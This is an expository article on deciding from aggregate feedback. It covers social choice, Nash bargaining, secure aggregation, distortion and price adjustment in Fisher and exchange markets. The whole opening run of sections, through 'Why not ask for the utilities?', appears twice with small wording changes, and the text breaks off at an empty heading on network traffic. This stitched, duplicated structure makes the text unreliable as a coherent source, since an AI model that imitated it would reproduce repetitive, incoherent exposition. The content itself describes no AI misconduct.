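# Combining many agents' preferences from aggregate feedback

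## What does it mean to decide from aggregate feedback?

Deciding from aggregate feedback is one way a group can sometimes reach a joint decision without anyone learning in full what its members want. A mediator, which may be a planner, an auctioneer, a server or an algorithm, puts a proposal to the agents, the people, organisations or AI systems whose preferences count in the decision. The agents answer in a limited form, such as by stating how much they would buy at a given price, making a small change to a draft budget, or picking the better of two texts. The mediator adds up or averages the answers, adjusts the proposal and asks again.

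Most of the vocabulary comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. Bargaining theory adds ideas of a fair compromise, and optimisation adds rules for improving a proposal step by step. Applications include markets, where a price rises or falls with total demand, and training language models on many people's pooled comparisons.

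### The propose-and-respond loop

*Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (Garg, Kamble and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that combines preferences one voter at a time, for groups that must choose a point in a continuous space, such as a division of a public budget. The algorithm starts from an initial proposal and draws a voter at random. The voter moves the proposal to the point they like best within a small permitted distance, and the result becomes the proposal for the next voter. The permitted distance in round t is the initial distance divided by t, so later voters can make only small changes. The algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the most recent proposals all lie within a small tolerance of one another.

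In other versions, many agents respond at once and the mediator sees only a count. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (Apple, 2025) describes such a system for learning what users' emails are typically about. Apple generates a set of artificial messages, such as an invitation to play tennis, and sends a numerical summary of each to a small number of devices whose owners have opted in. Each device picks the artificial message closest to a sample of its own recent emails and returns a deliberately noisy signal of its choice. Apple learns which messages devices chose most often, but not what any one device chose. If many devices choose the tennis message, Apple can add a similar one about soccer and run another round. This is closer to measurement than to collective decision, because the devices report which message resembles their emails rather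 than what their owners want, but the mechanics are the same.

When the proposal stops moving, the agents' responses balance each other. Judging whether it serves the group well also requires a way to describe what the agents want.

### Utility, welfare and compromise

Utilities are numbers that rank outcomes for one agent, and a cost is a utility with the sign reversed. A preference is ordinal when only the order of the numbers matters. For example, if someone likes tea best, coffee next and water least, the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe that ordinal preference equally well. A preference is cardinal when the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter.

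Choices between gambles are the usual way to give meaning to the gaps between utilities. Suppose, adapting an example from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), that Mr Smith finds a Buick for certain exactly as good as a 70% chance of a Cadillac and a 30% chance of no car. On a scale from 0 for no car to 1 for the Cadillac, the Buick is at 0.7. The paper points out that the zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so if u describes an agent, au + b does too for any positive a and any b.

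Smith's gambles don't tie his unit to anyone else's, which matters when we combine preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with more than two options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options only by how individuals rank those two, and avoiding a dictator. For welfare, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this impossibility to a lack of comparability between people. A common unit removes the impossibility, but giving each agent its own cardinal scale does not.

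An agent's ideal point is the possible outcome it likes best. A voter who wants a tax rate of 30%, and likes other rates less the further they are from it, has an ideal point of 30%.

Social welfare is a single measure of how well the whole group does, and it can be defined in more than one way. Suppose plan X brings two agents gains of 8 and 1, while plan Y brings them 4 and 4. X has the higher sum of gains, 9 to 8, but Y has the higher product, 16 to 8, because a small gain for either agent sharply lowers the product. Both plans are Pareto optimal, meaning that no available change would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. A plan with gains of 4 and 3 would not be, since Y gives the second agent more and the first agent the same. Pareto optimality therefore rules out waste, but it doesn't limit how unequal the gains can be.

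The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without agreement. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher sum (18 against 17) but a lower product (56 against 60). By Nash's account, tripling all of Jack's utilities would represent his preferences equally well. Nash's trade would then have the higher sum, 27 against 26, and would still have the higher product, 180 against 168. Multiplying one agent's gains by a positive constant multiplies every product by that constant, so the same trade remains best. Rescaling one agent's utilities can change which trade has the highest sum, so using sums requires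 a common unit from the start.

Nash derived the product from a few conditions: no other bargain would be better for both bargainers, a symmetrical situation gives them equal gains, and removing options they would not have chosen anyway does not change the bargain. He also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes, but a mediator who works from aggregate feedback does not have that knowledge.

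### Why not ask for the utilities?

The simplest reason is that people do not have the numbers ready. Garg and colleagues doubt that voters could score a fair number of possible budgets consistently, even if they had the patience to try, and think voters would find it much easier to pick a favourite from a few options or improve a draft. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) makes the same case for rankings, citing a long record of work in psychology and decision analysis showing that people find it burdensome to state precise utilities. Some researchers disagree and favour ballots on which voters score each option, say from 1 to 10. These ballots collect some information about intensity, though a score of 7 may not mean the same thing to different voters.

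Comparability remains a problem even when every agent can report a number. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) list several ways reported utilities can be stretched unevenly. For example, agents may exaggerate to pull the outcome their way, or a model fitted to an agent's choices may get the order right but the gaps wrong. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask each agent only for the direction in which it would most like the proposal to move, which such stretching doesn't change.

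However, a procedure that uses only the order of each agent's preferences must return the same outcome if one agent's utilities are multiplied by a thousand, even though this may change which outcome has the highest total utility. Garg and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can find that outcome from the order alone without a further assumption, such as that all agents' utilities lie on the same scale. This seems to me the hardest limit on the approach, because adding respondents or rounds cannot remove it.

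## What does it mean to decide from aggregate feedback?

Deciding from aggregate feedback is one way a group can sometimes reach a joint decision without anyone ever learning in full what its members want. A mediator, which may be a planner, an auctioneer, a server or an algorithm, puts a proposal to the agents, the people, organisations or AI systems whose preferences count in the decision. The agents answer in a limited form, for example by stating how much they would buy at a given price, making a small change to a draft budget, or picking the better of two texts. The mediator adds up or averages the answers, adjusts the proposal and asks again.

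Most of the vocabulary comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. Bargaining theory adds ideas of fair compromise, and optimisation adds rules for improving a proposal step by step. Applications include markets, where a price rises or falls with total demand, and training language models on many people's pooled comparisons.

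### The propose-and-respond loop

*Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (Garg, Kamble and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that combines preferences one voter at a time, for groups that must choose a point in a continuous space, such as a division of a public budget. The algorithm starts from an initial proposal and draws a voter at random. The voter moves the proposal to the point they like best within a small permitted distance, and the result becomes the proposal for the next voter. In round t, the permitted distance is the initial distance divided by t, so later voters can make only small changes. The algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the most recent proposals all lie within a small tolerance of one another.

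In other versions, many agents respond at once and the mediator sees only a count. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (Apple, 2025) describes such a system for learning what users' emails are typically about. Apple generates a set of artificial messages, such as an invitation to play tennis, and sends a numerical summary of each to a small number of devices whose owners have opted in. Each device picks the message closest to a sample of its own recent emails and returns a deliberately noisy signal of its choice. Apple learns which messages devices chose most often, but not what any one device chose. If many devices choose the tennis message, Apple can add a similar one about soccer and run another round. The mechanics are the same as in a collective decision, but this is closer to measurement because the devices report which message resembles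 their emails, not what their owners want.

When the proposal stops moving, the responses are in balance, but this doesn't establish that the outcome serves the group well. Judging that requires a way to describe what the agents want.

### Utility, welfare and compromise

A utility is a number used to rank an outcome for one agent, and a cost is a utility with the sign reversed. A preference is ordinal when only the order of the numbers matters. For example, if someone likes tea best, coffee next and water least, the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe that ordinal preference equally well. A preference is cardinal when the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter.

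The usual way to give the gaps a meaning is through choices between gambles. Suppose Mr Smith is indifferent between getting a Buick for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of a Cadillac and a 30% chance of no car. On a scale where no car is 0 and the Cadillac is 1, the Buick is 0.7. Mr Smith and the cars come from *The Bargaining Problem*, where Nash (1950) pointed out that the zero and unit of such a scale can be chosen freely, so if u describes an agent, au + b does too for any positive a.

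We can't use Smith's gambles to compare his unit with anyone else's, which matters when we combine preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with more than two options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options only by how individuals rank those two, and letting no single person dictate the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* attributes this impossibility, in the case of welfare, to a lack of comparability between people. The impossibility remains if each agent has its own cardinal scale, but a common unit removes it.

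An agent's ideal point is the outcome it likes best. A voter who likes a tax rate of 30% best, and likes other rates less the further they are from 30%, has an ideal point of 30%.

Social welfare is a single measure of how well the whole group does, and it can be calculated in more than one way. For example, suppose plan X gives two agents gains of 8 and 1, while plan Y gives them 4 and 4. X has the higher sum (9 versus 8), but Y has the higher product (16 versus 8), because one small gain sharply reduces the product. Both plans are Pareto optimal, meaning that no available change would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. A plan with gains of 4 and 3 would not be Pareto optimal, since Y gives one agent more without giving the other less. Pareto optimality rules out wasted gains, but it doesn't limit how unequal the gains can be.

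The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without agreement. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher sum (18 against 17) but a lower product (56 against 60). If all of Jack's utilities are tripled, which changes only his unit, the bargaining solution has the higher sum (27 against 26) and still has the higher product (180 against 168). Multiplying one agent's gains by a positive constant multiplies every product by that constant, so the same trade still has the highest product. It can change which trade has the highest sum, so maximising the sum requires a common unit of utility.

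Nash derived the product from a few conditions: the bargainers never settle for a deal when another would be better for both, a symmetrical situation yields equal gains, and removing options they would not have chosen does not change the bargain. He also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes, but a mediator who works from aggregate feedback lacks that knowledge.

### Why not ask for the utilities?

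The simplest reason is that people cannot readily state their utilities as numbers. Garg and colleagues doubt that voters could score a fair number of possible budgets consistently, even if they had the patience to try, and think it much easier for them to pick a favourite from a few options or improve a draft. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) makes a similar case for rankings, since decision analysts and psychologists have long recognised that stating precise utilities is burdensome. Some researchers disagree and favour ballots on which voters score each option, say from 1 to 10. These ballots collect some information about how strongly voters feel, though one voter's 7 may not mean the same as another's.

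That difficulty remains even when every agent can produce a number. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) list several ways utilities can be stretched unevenly. For example, agents may exaggerate to pull the outcome their way, or a model fitted to an agent's choices may rank the options roughly correctly but get the gaps between them wrong. They therefore ask each agent only for the direction in which it would most like the proposal to move, which such stretching doesn't change.

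However, a procedure that uses only the order of each agent's preferences must return the same outcome when one agent's utilities are a thousand times larger, even though a different outcome may well then have the highest total utility. Garg and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can find the welfare maximum from such answers without a further assumption, for example that everybody's utilities lie on the same scale. Adding respondents or rounds does not remove the need for such an assumption.

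An agent may also know its utilities but prefer to keep them private, like a firm that doesn't want to reveal its costs. Sometimes there is too much information to collect. Boutilier and colleagues mention software agents that can easily compute exact utilities but have too little communication capacity to send them all. With language models, the possible answers to a prompt are practically unlimited, so developers can collect only a small sample of comparisons from a small part of the population.

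### Three levels of information

A mediator who does not know the utilities may still know quite a lot, or very little.

At the most informative level, the mediator sees each agent's response and knows whose it is. In Gupta and colleagues' procedure, the mediator does not know the agents' utilities, but it receives a preferred direction from each agent. Because it knows which agent sent each direction, it can follow an agent from round to round and give more weight to one whose ideal point is still far away.

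With anonymous samples, the mediator sees individual responses but cannot link them to persistent identities. Developers who train language models on human comparisons are usually in this position. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model each respondent as a fresh draw from the population who may contribute as little as one comparison. Without labels linking the answers, the developer cannot sort like-minded people into groups and estimate what each group wants. In practice, much of the remaining detail is lost too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that most of the methods they survey take only one input, the share of the population that prefers one answer to another.

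At the least informative level, the mediator receives only the total. A seller who knows only how much the whole market would buy at a given price is in this position. Cryptography can also limit the mediator to the total deliberately. In secure aggregation, each agent adds a random mask to its response before sending it, and the masks cancel in the sum. Suppose three agents hold the numbers 3, 5 and 9, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. Their masks are 40, 75 and 85, which add up to 200 and therefore count as zero. The server receives 43, 80 and 94. Each number looks random, but they add up to 217, whose last two digits give the true total, 17.

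The early protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) was designed so that the server would learn nothing beyond what the sum implies. If an agent drops out halfway, its mask goes missing and the others no longer cancel. The protocol therefore uses secret sharing, in which agents give one another pieces of their secrets so that those who remain can repair the sum. *Towards Sparse Federated Analytics* (2021) put the practical limit of the first scalable protocol at about a thousand participants per sum; according to *Distributed HDMM* (2025), recent ones reach thousands or millions. The masks do not reduce accuracy. However, the sum itself can reveal an agent's number. If only two agents take part and the mediator publishes the total, each can subtract its own number to find the other's.

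Whether anonymous samples reveal more than a total depends on the question. For a single yes-or-no question they don't, because unsigned ballots contain only the number of yeses and the number of respondents. For numerical answers they can reveal much more. If three agents ask for changes of −2, −2 and +4, the total is zero, just as it is when all three are content with the proposal. A mediator who sees the unsigned answers would notice the conflict, while one who sees only the total would stop in both cases.

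### What a share leaves out

Even an accurate count of preferences can favor the option that leaves a group worse off overall. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 prefer option A to option B. If those 60 gain 1 each from choosing A and the other 40 lose 1 each, A brings a net gain of 20. In a second group with the same split, the 60 still gain 1 each but the 40 lose 3 each, so A brings 60 in gains and 120 in losses, a net loss of 60. The mediator receives the same report from both groups, that 60% prefer A.

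The difference is the stake, meaning how much more utility a person gets from the option they prefer than from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that majority rule maximises total utility when stakes are equal, so a mediator then needs only the share of people who prefer each option. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that when stakes are unequal, total utility is highest if each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. In the group with the larger losses, the 40 would then outvote the 60 by 120 to 60. But the mediator cannot apply these weights, because a count of preferences does not include the stakes.

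Social choice theorists measure the possible damage by distortion, which is the welfare of the best option divided by the welfare of the chosen one, in the worst case that fits the reports. If everyone's less preferred option is worth zero to them, A is worth 60 in total and B 120, so a mediator who follows the majority gets half the available welfare. If the minority's stake were 30 instead of 3, the ratio would be 20, with the same reports. Without some bound on utilities, distortion can be arbitrarily large. Even under a mild restriction on utilities, Boutilier and colleagues found sets of rankings for which every rule, including rules that choose partly at random, has a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options.

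### Three agents and one number

A small example is enough to compare procedures. Three agents must agree on a number x between 0 and 1, such as the share of a common fund that goes to one of two projects. Their ideal points are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Each agent's loss is the squared distance between x and its ideal point, so the three losses are (x − 0.2)², (x − 0.3)² and (x − 0.9)². Squaring gives large distances disproportionate weight, so being 0.4 away produces four times the loss of being 0.2 away.

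Suppose the mediator starts with x = 0.5 and asks whether the number should be lower or higher. If it sees signed responses, it learns that the agents at 0.2 and 0.3 want a lower number and the agent at 0.9 wants a higher one. If it draws unsigned answers at random, it gets "lower" about two times in three. If it sees only the total, it learns that the vote was two to one. The agents' costs at x = 0.5 are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.16, so the outvoted agent's cost is greater than the other two combined, but the mediator can't learn this from the answers at any of the three levels.

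## How can prices coordinate many agents when only total demand is seen?

Price adjustment is the oldest procedure for a mediator who receives only totals. The mediator announces a price for every good, each agent decides how much of each it would buy, and the mediator learns the sum of these demands. It then raises the price of any good whose total demand exceeds supply, lowers the price of any good whose demand falls short, and repeats the process. The French economist Léon Walras described this procedure in 1874 and named it tâtonnement, French for groping. In the standard version, nobody trades until demand matches supply.

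The mediator adjusts each good's price based on its excess demand, which is total demand at the current prices minus supply. If good j has price pⱼ and excess demand zⱼ, the simplest rule changes the price to pⱼ + ηzⱼ, where the step size η is a small positive number. A common variant multiplies the price by 1 + ηzⱼ. Under either rule, the mediator needs one number per good in each round, however many agents take part.

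Much of the research on tâtonnement is about whether it explains how real markets find their prices. *Tâtonnement in Homothetic Fisher Markets* (Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald, 2023) cites laboratory experiments in which prices moved as the process predicts, but sceptics have long objected that real markets have no auctioneer who calls out prices and waits. That objection has little force when the mediator is a program written to follow the rule. It then matters whether the prices settle and whether the outcome is good.

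### Fixed budgets and fixed supply

The clearest results concern the Fisher market, named after the economist Irving Fisher, who built a hydraulic machine in the 1890s to compute its prices. Each buyer has a fixed budget of money, which has no use outside the market. The goods are divisible and in fixed supply, with units chosen so that there is one unit of each. An equilibrium is a set of prices and a division of the goods such that every buyer has the best bundle it can afford and every good with a positive price sells out.

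Suppose Ana and Ben each have a budget of 1. Whatever the prices, Ana spends 0.8 on good 1 and 0.2 on good 2, while Ben spends 0.4 on good 1 and 0.6 on good 2. At prices p₁ and p₂, Ana buys 0.8/p₁ units of good 1 and Ben buys 0.4/p₁, so total demand is 1.2/p₁ for good 1 and, by the same calculation, 0.8/p₂ for good 2. The mediator, who knows none of this, starts with both prices at 1, learns that total demand is 1.2 for good 1 and 0.8 for good 2, and multiplies each price by 1 plus half the good's excess demand.

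| Round | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Total demand for good 1 | Total demand for good 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1.200 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.091 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 1.043 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 1.175 | 0.825 | 1.021 | 0.970 |
| Limit | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Each round halves the remaining distance, so after ten rounds both prices are within 0.0002 of the limit. At the limit prices, Ana buys two thirds of good 1 and a quarter of good 2, and Ben buys the rest.

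If Cara and Dan, who each spend 0.6 on good 1 and 0.4 on good 2, replace Ana and Ben, total demand is still 1.2/p₁ and 0.8/p₂ at all prices. The mediator therefore cannot distinguish the two pairs, however many more rounds it runs, but it finds the right prices for both. At those prices, Cara and Dan each take half of each good, while Ana and Ben take the unequal bundles they prefer.

Ana and Ben both do better buying at the limit prices than they would with half of everything each, which is how a mediator who knew only the totals might reasonably divide the goods. Let x and y be the amounts of the two goods that a buyer gets. A buyer with utility x^0.8 · y^0.2 spends its budget as Ana does, and one with utility x^0.4 · y^0.6 spends it as Ben does. Half of everything gives each of them a utility of 0.5, while the bundles they buy at the limit prices give Ana 0.548 and Ben 0.542. Doubling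 a bundle doubles these utilities, so Ana does as well as she would with about 10% more of each good than an equal split provides, and Ben does as well as he would with about 8% more.

Total demand doesn't show who wants what, but the mediator doesn't need to know, because each buyer uses its own preferences to choose a bundle. Buyers could even send their demands through secure aggregation, although whoever hands over the goods will see the bundles. This approach works only if buyers can take different bundles. The three agents who had to agree on one number between 0 and 1 all get the same outcome, so a posted price would not settle their disagreement in this way.

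### The welfare problem behind the prices

The equilibrium of a Fisher market also solves a welfare problem, which Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale formulated in 1959. If buyer i has budget bᵢ and gets utility uᵢ(xᵢ) from bundle xᵢ, the Eisenberg-Gale programme is to divide the goods so as to maximise

b₁ log u₁(x₁) + b₂ log u₂(x₂) + … + bₙ log uₙ(xₙ)

without handing out more of any good than there is. With equal budgets, this is the same as maximising the product of the utilities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The equilibrium is then the Nash bargaining solution for buyers who would get nothing, worth zero, without agreement.

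The utilities need a particular form for this to work. As with Nash's product, multiplying Ana's utility by a thousand doesn't change the best division. Squaring it would leave her choices unchanged but double her logarithm and so count her twice, so the programme uses the scale on which doubling a bundle doubles its utility. Nash's scale came from choices between gambles, and a cautious buyer may not value a doubled bundle twice as much when gambling. If buyers differ in their attitude to risk, the market outcome can therefore differ from the one Nash's utilities would give. Still, the fixed budgets and the proportional scale help a great deal. Without them, a mediator who learns only the agents' preferred directions cannot in general find the Nash bargaining solution.

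The prices come from the dual of the programme, a companion problem in which the unknowns are prices instead of bundles. Drop the supply limits and charge pⱼ for each unit of good j that buyers take beyond the one available, with a matching credit if they take less. For given prices p, let φ(p) be the highest value that any choice of bundles can then reach:

φ(p) = max [ Σᵢ bᵢ log uᵢ(xᵢ) − Σⱼ pⱼ (total taken of good j − 1) ]

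The dual problem is to find the prices that minimize φ. For any fixed choice of bundles, the expression in brackets is a linear function of the prices. The maximum of many linear functions is convex, or bowl-shaped, so φ has no local minimum above the global one where a downhill search could get stuck.

At fixed prices, the mediator's problem of finding the best bundles splits into a separate one for each buyer, which is to maximise bᵢ log uᵢ(xᵢ) minus the cost of xᵢ. Suppose a buyer scales a bundle that costs c by a factor t. This multiplies the buyer's utility by t, which adds bᵢ log t to the first term, and the cost becomes tc. The difference is largest when tc = bᵢ, so the buyer spends exactly its budget. Among the bundles that cost bᵢ, it picks the one with the highest utility. The buyer would demand the same bundle in the market, so buyers solve their parts of the problem by stating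 their demands.

If the price of good j rises by a tiny amount δ and buyers keep their bundles, the bracketed expression changes by δ(1 − total demand for good j). Buyers will adjust their bundles slightly, but because those bundles were already optimal, the adjustment changes the value only by an amount of order δ². The slope of φ in the direction of pⱼ is therefore 1 minus total demand, or −zⱼ, so φ falls fastest in the direction of excess demand z. A mediator who adds ηz to the prices is running gradient descent, the standard method of minimising a function by repeated small steps downhill, on a welfare problem that contains every buyer's utility. The multiplicative rule scales each step by the current price, but it moves every price in the same direction as the additive rule, so it also reduces φ when the steps are small.

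For Ana and Ben, φ is p₁ + p₂ − 1.2 log p₁ − 0.8 log p₂ plus a constant. Without the constant, φ falls from 2.000 at the starting prices to 1.970 after one round and 1.962 after two, approaching its minimum of 1.960. For Cara and Dan, the formula is the same except for the constant, which depends on how each buyer splits its budget. Total demand determines the slope of φ but not the constant, so the mediator can maximise the Eisenberg-Gale measure of welfare without learning how much welfare it has achieved.

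### Which markets settle, and how fast?

Moving prices in a downhill direction does not guarantee that they reach equilibrium, because a step can overshoot. The early convergence results avoided this problem by letting prices move continuously. Kenneth Arrow, H. D. Block and Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1959 that such a process reaches equilibrium if raising the price of one good never lowers demand for another. This condition holds for tea and coffee but not for printers and ink, where a higher price for one reduces demand for both.

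Cheung, Cole and Devanur, in *Tatonnement Beyond Gross Substitutes?*, replaced this condition with the existence of a convex potential, meaning a convex function of the prices whose slope always equals minus excess demand. The function φ is such a potential, so all markets whose equilibria solve an Eisenberg-Gale programme qualify. When demand varies smoothly with prices, a market can also be tested directly. A small rise in the price of ink must change demand for printers by exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of printers changes demand for ink, and the table of all such effects must satisfy a sign condition that makes the potential convex. For Fisher markets that pass, Cheung and colleagues prove that a family of continuous price adjustments converges to equilibrium, provided that prices and their rates of change stay bounded over any finite time.

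A mediator who works in rounds needs a result about steps of finite length, and these depend on how readily buyers substitute one good for another. Economists often describe this with utilities of the form

(a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … )^(1/ρ)

where ρ is at most 1. At ρ = 1 the goods are perfect substitutes, like two brands of the same drink. As ρ approaches 0, buyers spend fixed shares of their budgets, as Ana and Ben do. Negative values describe complements, and as ρ falls without limit we reach buyers who want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Economists call the last kind of utility Leontief.

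Cheung and colleagues measure distance from equilibrium by how far φ lies above its minimum. For complements with a finite ρ, the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round, so ten times the precision takes a fixed number of extra rounds. For Leontief buyers, the guarantee is weaker, and ten times the precision may take ten times as many rounds. Some of that slowness is unavoidable, because in one market they construct, with two goods and two Leontief buyers, the number of rounds must grow at least with the square root of the precision.

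These guarantees also depend on the step size, which a mediator that sees only total demand may not be able to set. The rule multiplies each price by exp(zⱼ/γ), where a larger γ means a smaller step. For the complements with finite ρ, the mediator can calculate γ from the totals it already receives, as five times the current total demand for the good, or five if that demand is below one unit. For Leontief buyers, however, Cheung and colleagues fix γ at the start from a formula that includes the proportions in which each buyer wants the goods, which the mediator doesn't know. A reliable upper limit on total demand over the whole run would work instead, but the mediator can't derive one from the totals so far.

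Goktas and colleagues extend the discrete results to homothetic Fisher markets, in which a buyer who finds two bundles equally good still does when both are scaled by the same factor. They summarise how sharply buyers respond to prices in one number, ε. When one price rises by 1%, the cheapest bundle that gives a buyer a certain level of utility may change, and ε is the largest resulting percentage change in the amount of any good, across all buyers. After T rounds, the remaining distance is at most proportional to (1 + ε²)/T. Leontief buyers never change their proportions, so ε is 0 and the result matches the earlier rate. As goods become closer substitutes, ε grows, and for perfect substitutes it is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

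Perfect substitutes are a practical problem as well as a gap in the theory. *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (Nan, Gao and Kroer, 2025) gives an example of one buyer with a budget of 1 who values two goods equally. The equilibrium prices are 0.50 each. Suppose the mediator starts at 0.50 and 0.51 and uses the additive rule with a step size of 0.01. The buyer spends everything on the cheaper good and asks for two units, so excess demand is 1 for that good and −1 for the other. The prices become 0.51 and 0.50, the buyer switches to the other good, and the prices change back, so the cycle repeats forever. Even at the exact equilibrium prices, the buyer would be just as happy with two units of one good as with one of each, so somebody would still have to break the tie.

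The cycle in this example is only as wide as the step, and Nan and colleagues prove that this is typical. If the starting prices are not too low and the step size is small enough, prices approach equilibrium at a geometric rate until they are within a small neighbourhood of it, which shrinks towards zero with the step size. They also simulated a market using film ratings, treating 691 raters as buyers, 632 films as goods and each rating as the buyer's value for the film. Larger steps got close to equilibrium sooner but left a larger error. This error is harmless for most purposes, since a mediator can reduce the step size as it goes. But the safe starting prices and step size in the proof again depend on individual valuations, so a mediator would probably have to find them by trial and error.

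All these results assume that buyers state their true demands at the announced prices. A large buyer may gain by misstating its demand, though Cheung and colleagues note that this power becomes negligible as each buyer's share of the market shrinks toward zero.

### When incomes depend on prices

In a general exchange economy, agents bring goods instead of money and can spend whatever their goods are worth. Walras hoped his process would find equilibrium prices here too, but in 1960 Herbert Scarf showed by example that it can fail.

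Scarf's economy has three goods and three traders, each of whom owns one unit of one good. The first trader owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts. The second owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3 in equal amounts, and the third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1 in equal amounts. The first trader's unit is worth p₁, and one unit each of goods 1 and 2 costs p₁ + p₂, so this trader demands p₁/(p₁ + p₂) units of each. In equilibrium, all three prices are equal, and each trader exchanges half a unit of its own good for half a unit of the other good it wants.

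Suppose the prices start at 1, 2 and 3. Excess demand is then about 0.08 for good 1, −0.27 for good 2 and 0.15 for good 3, so the mediator raises the price of good 3, which is already the most expensive. If the prices move continuously at a rate equal to excess demand, the sum of their squares stays at 14, because traders spend exactly what they earn and the total value of excess demand is therefore zero. Substituting the demands shows that the product of the prices also stays constant, at 6. The equilibrium prices are equal, and equal prices whose squares add up to 14 have a product of about 10.1, so the prices never reach equilibrium and instead circle it indefinitely.

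The traders in Scarf's economy have Leontief utilities, but Cheung and colleagues proved that a Fisher market of Leontief buyers does converge. The markets differ because Fisher buyers have fixed budgets, while the budgets in Scarf's economy depend on prices. Suppose all prices are 1. With fixed budgets of 1, raising p₂ reduces demand for good 1 at a rate of 1/4, and raising p₁ reduces demand for good 2 at the same rate. In Scarf's economy, raising p₂ also reduces demand for good 1 at a rate of 1/4, but raising p₁ makes the first trader richer, which increases demand for good 2 at a rate of 1/4. Because these two effects have opposite signs, the economy fails the symmetry test and has no potential for the mediator to descend.

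In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that total demand in an exchange economy can have almost no structure. Their result covers any continuous function that assigns an excess demand to each good at each set of prices, provided that doubling all prices leaves the function unchanged and the total value of excess demand is zero. As long as we consider only prices that stay some distance from zero, there is an economy with exactly that total excess demand, with as many traders as goods, all with ordinary, well-behaved preferences. Prices can therefore circle without settling, as in Scarf's example, and an economy can have several equilibria or behave even worse.

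The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem rules out any general argument that sensible individuals produce well-behaved total demand. It doesn't establish that economies with badly behaved demand are common, since its proof uses whatever preferences and possessions produce the required demand function. Mantel later proved a version in which every trader has homothetic preferences, so these preferences alone don't explain why homothetic Fisher markets are well behaved, and the fixed budgets are also essential.

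More information about total demand can help. Steve Smale proposed a process that uses each good's excess demand and the rate at which it responds to each price. The process converges in most economies, but with 100 goods it requires estimating 10,000 responses as well as 100 excess demands. Even so, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 2010 that no price adjustment based on excess demand can find an equilibrium in every economy within a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Goktas, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2021), in *Tâtonnement beyond Constant Elasticity of Substitution*, quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain on why this matters to economists: "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." A mediator who can choose the rules can make the problem easier by handing out fixed budgets.

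### Whose preferences weigh most?

Fixed budgets make the prices settle, but they also determine whose preferences count most. In the Eisenberg-Gale programme, each buyer's budget is the weight on its log utility. If Ana's budget rises from 1 to 2 and she divides it in the same proportions, the equilibrium prices of goods 1 and 2 become 2 and 1. Ana now gets 0.8 of good 1 and 0.4 of good 2, up from 2/3 and 1/4. Ben gets less of both goods, although his tastes and budget have not changed.

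When budgets are people's own money, the procedure therefore maximises a measure of welfare that gives richer people more weight. The result is still Pareto optimal, but that is a weak requirement. If the mediator issues an artificial currency instead, it has to decide openly how much each agent gets. Equal budgets have the advantage that nobody prefers another buyer's bundle to their own, because they could have bought that bundle instead.

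Even with equal budgets, the procedure doesn't respond to how strongly people feel. Suppose Ana's life depends on good 1 while Ben merely enjoys both goods. As long as she spends her budget in the same proportions, her demand and the outcome stay the same. She can show that she wants good 1 more than good 2, but because the money is useless elsewhere, she can't show that she wants anything more than Ben does. A designer who thinks one agent's needs are more urgent has to build that into the budgets, using information that total demand doesn't contain.

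### Network traffic and transaction fees

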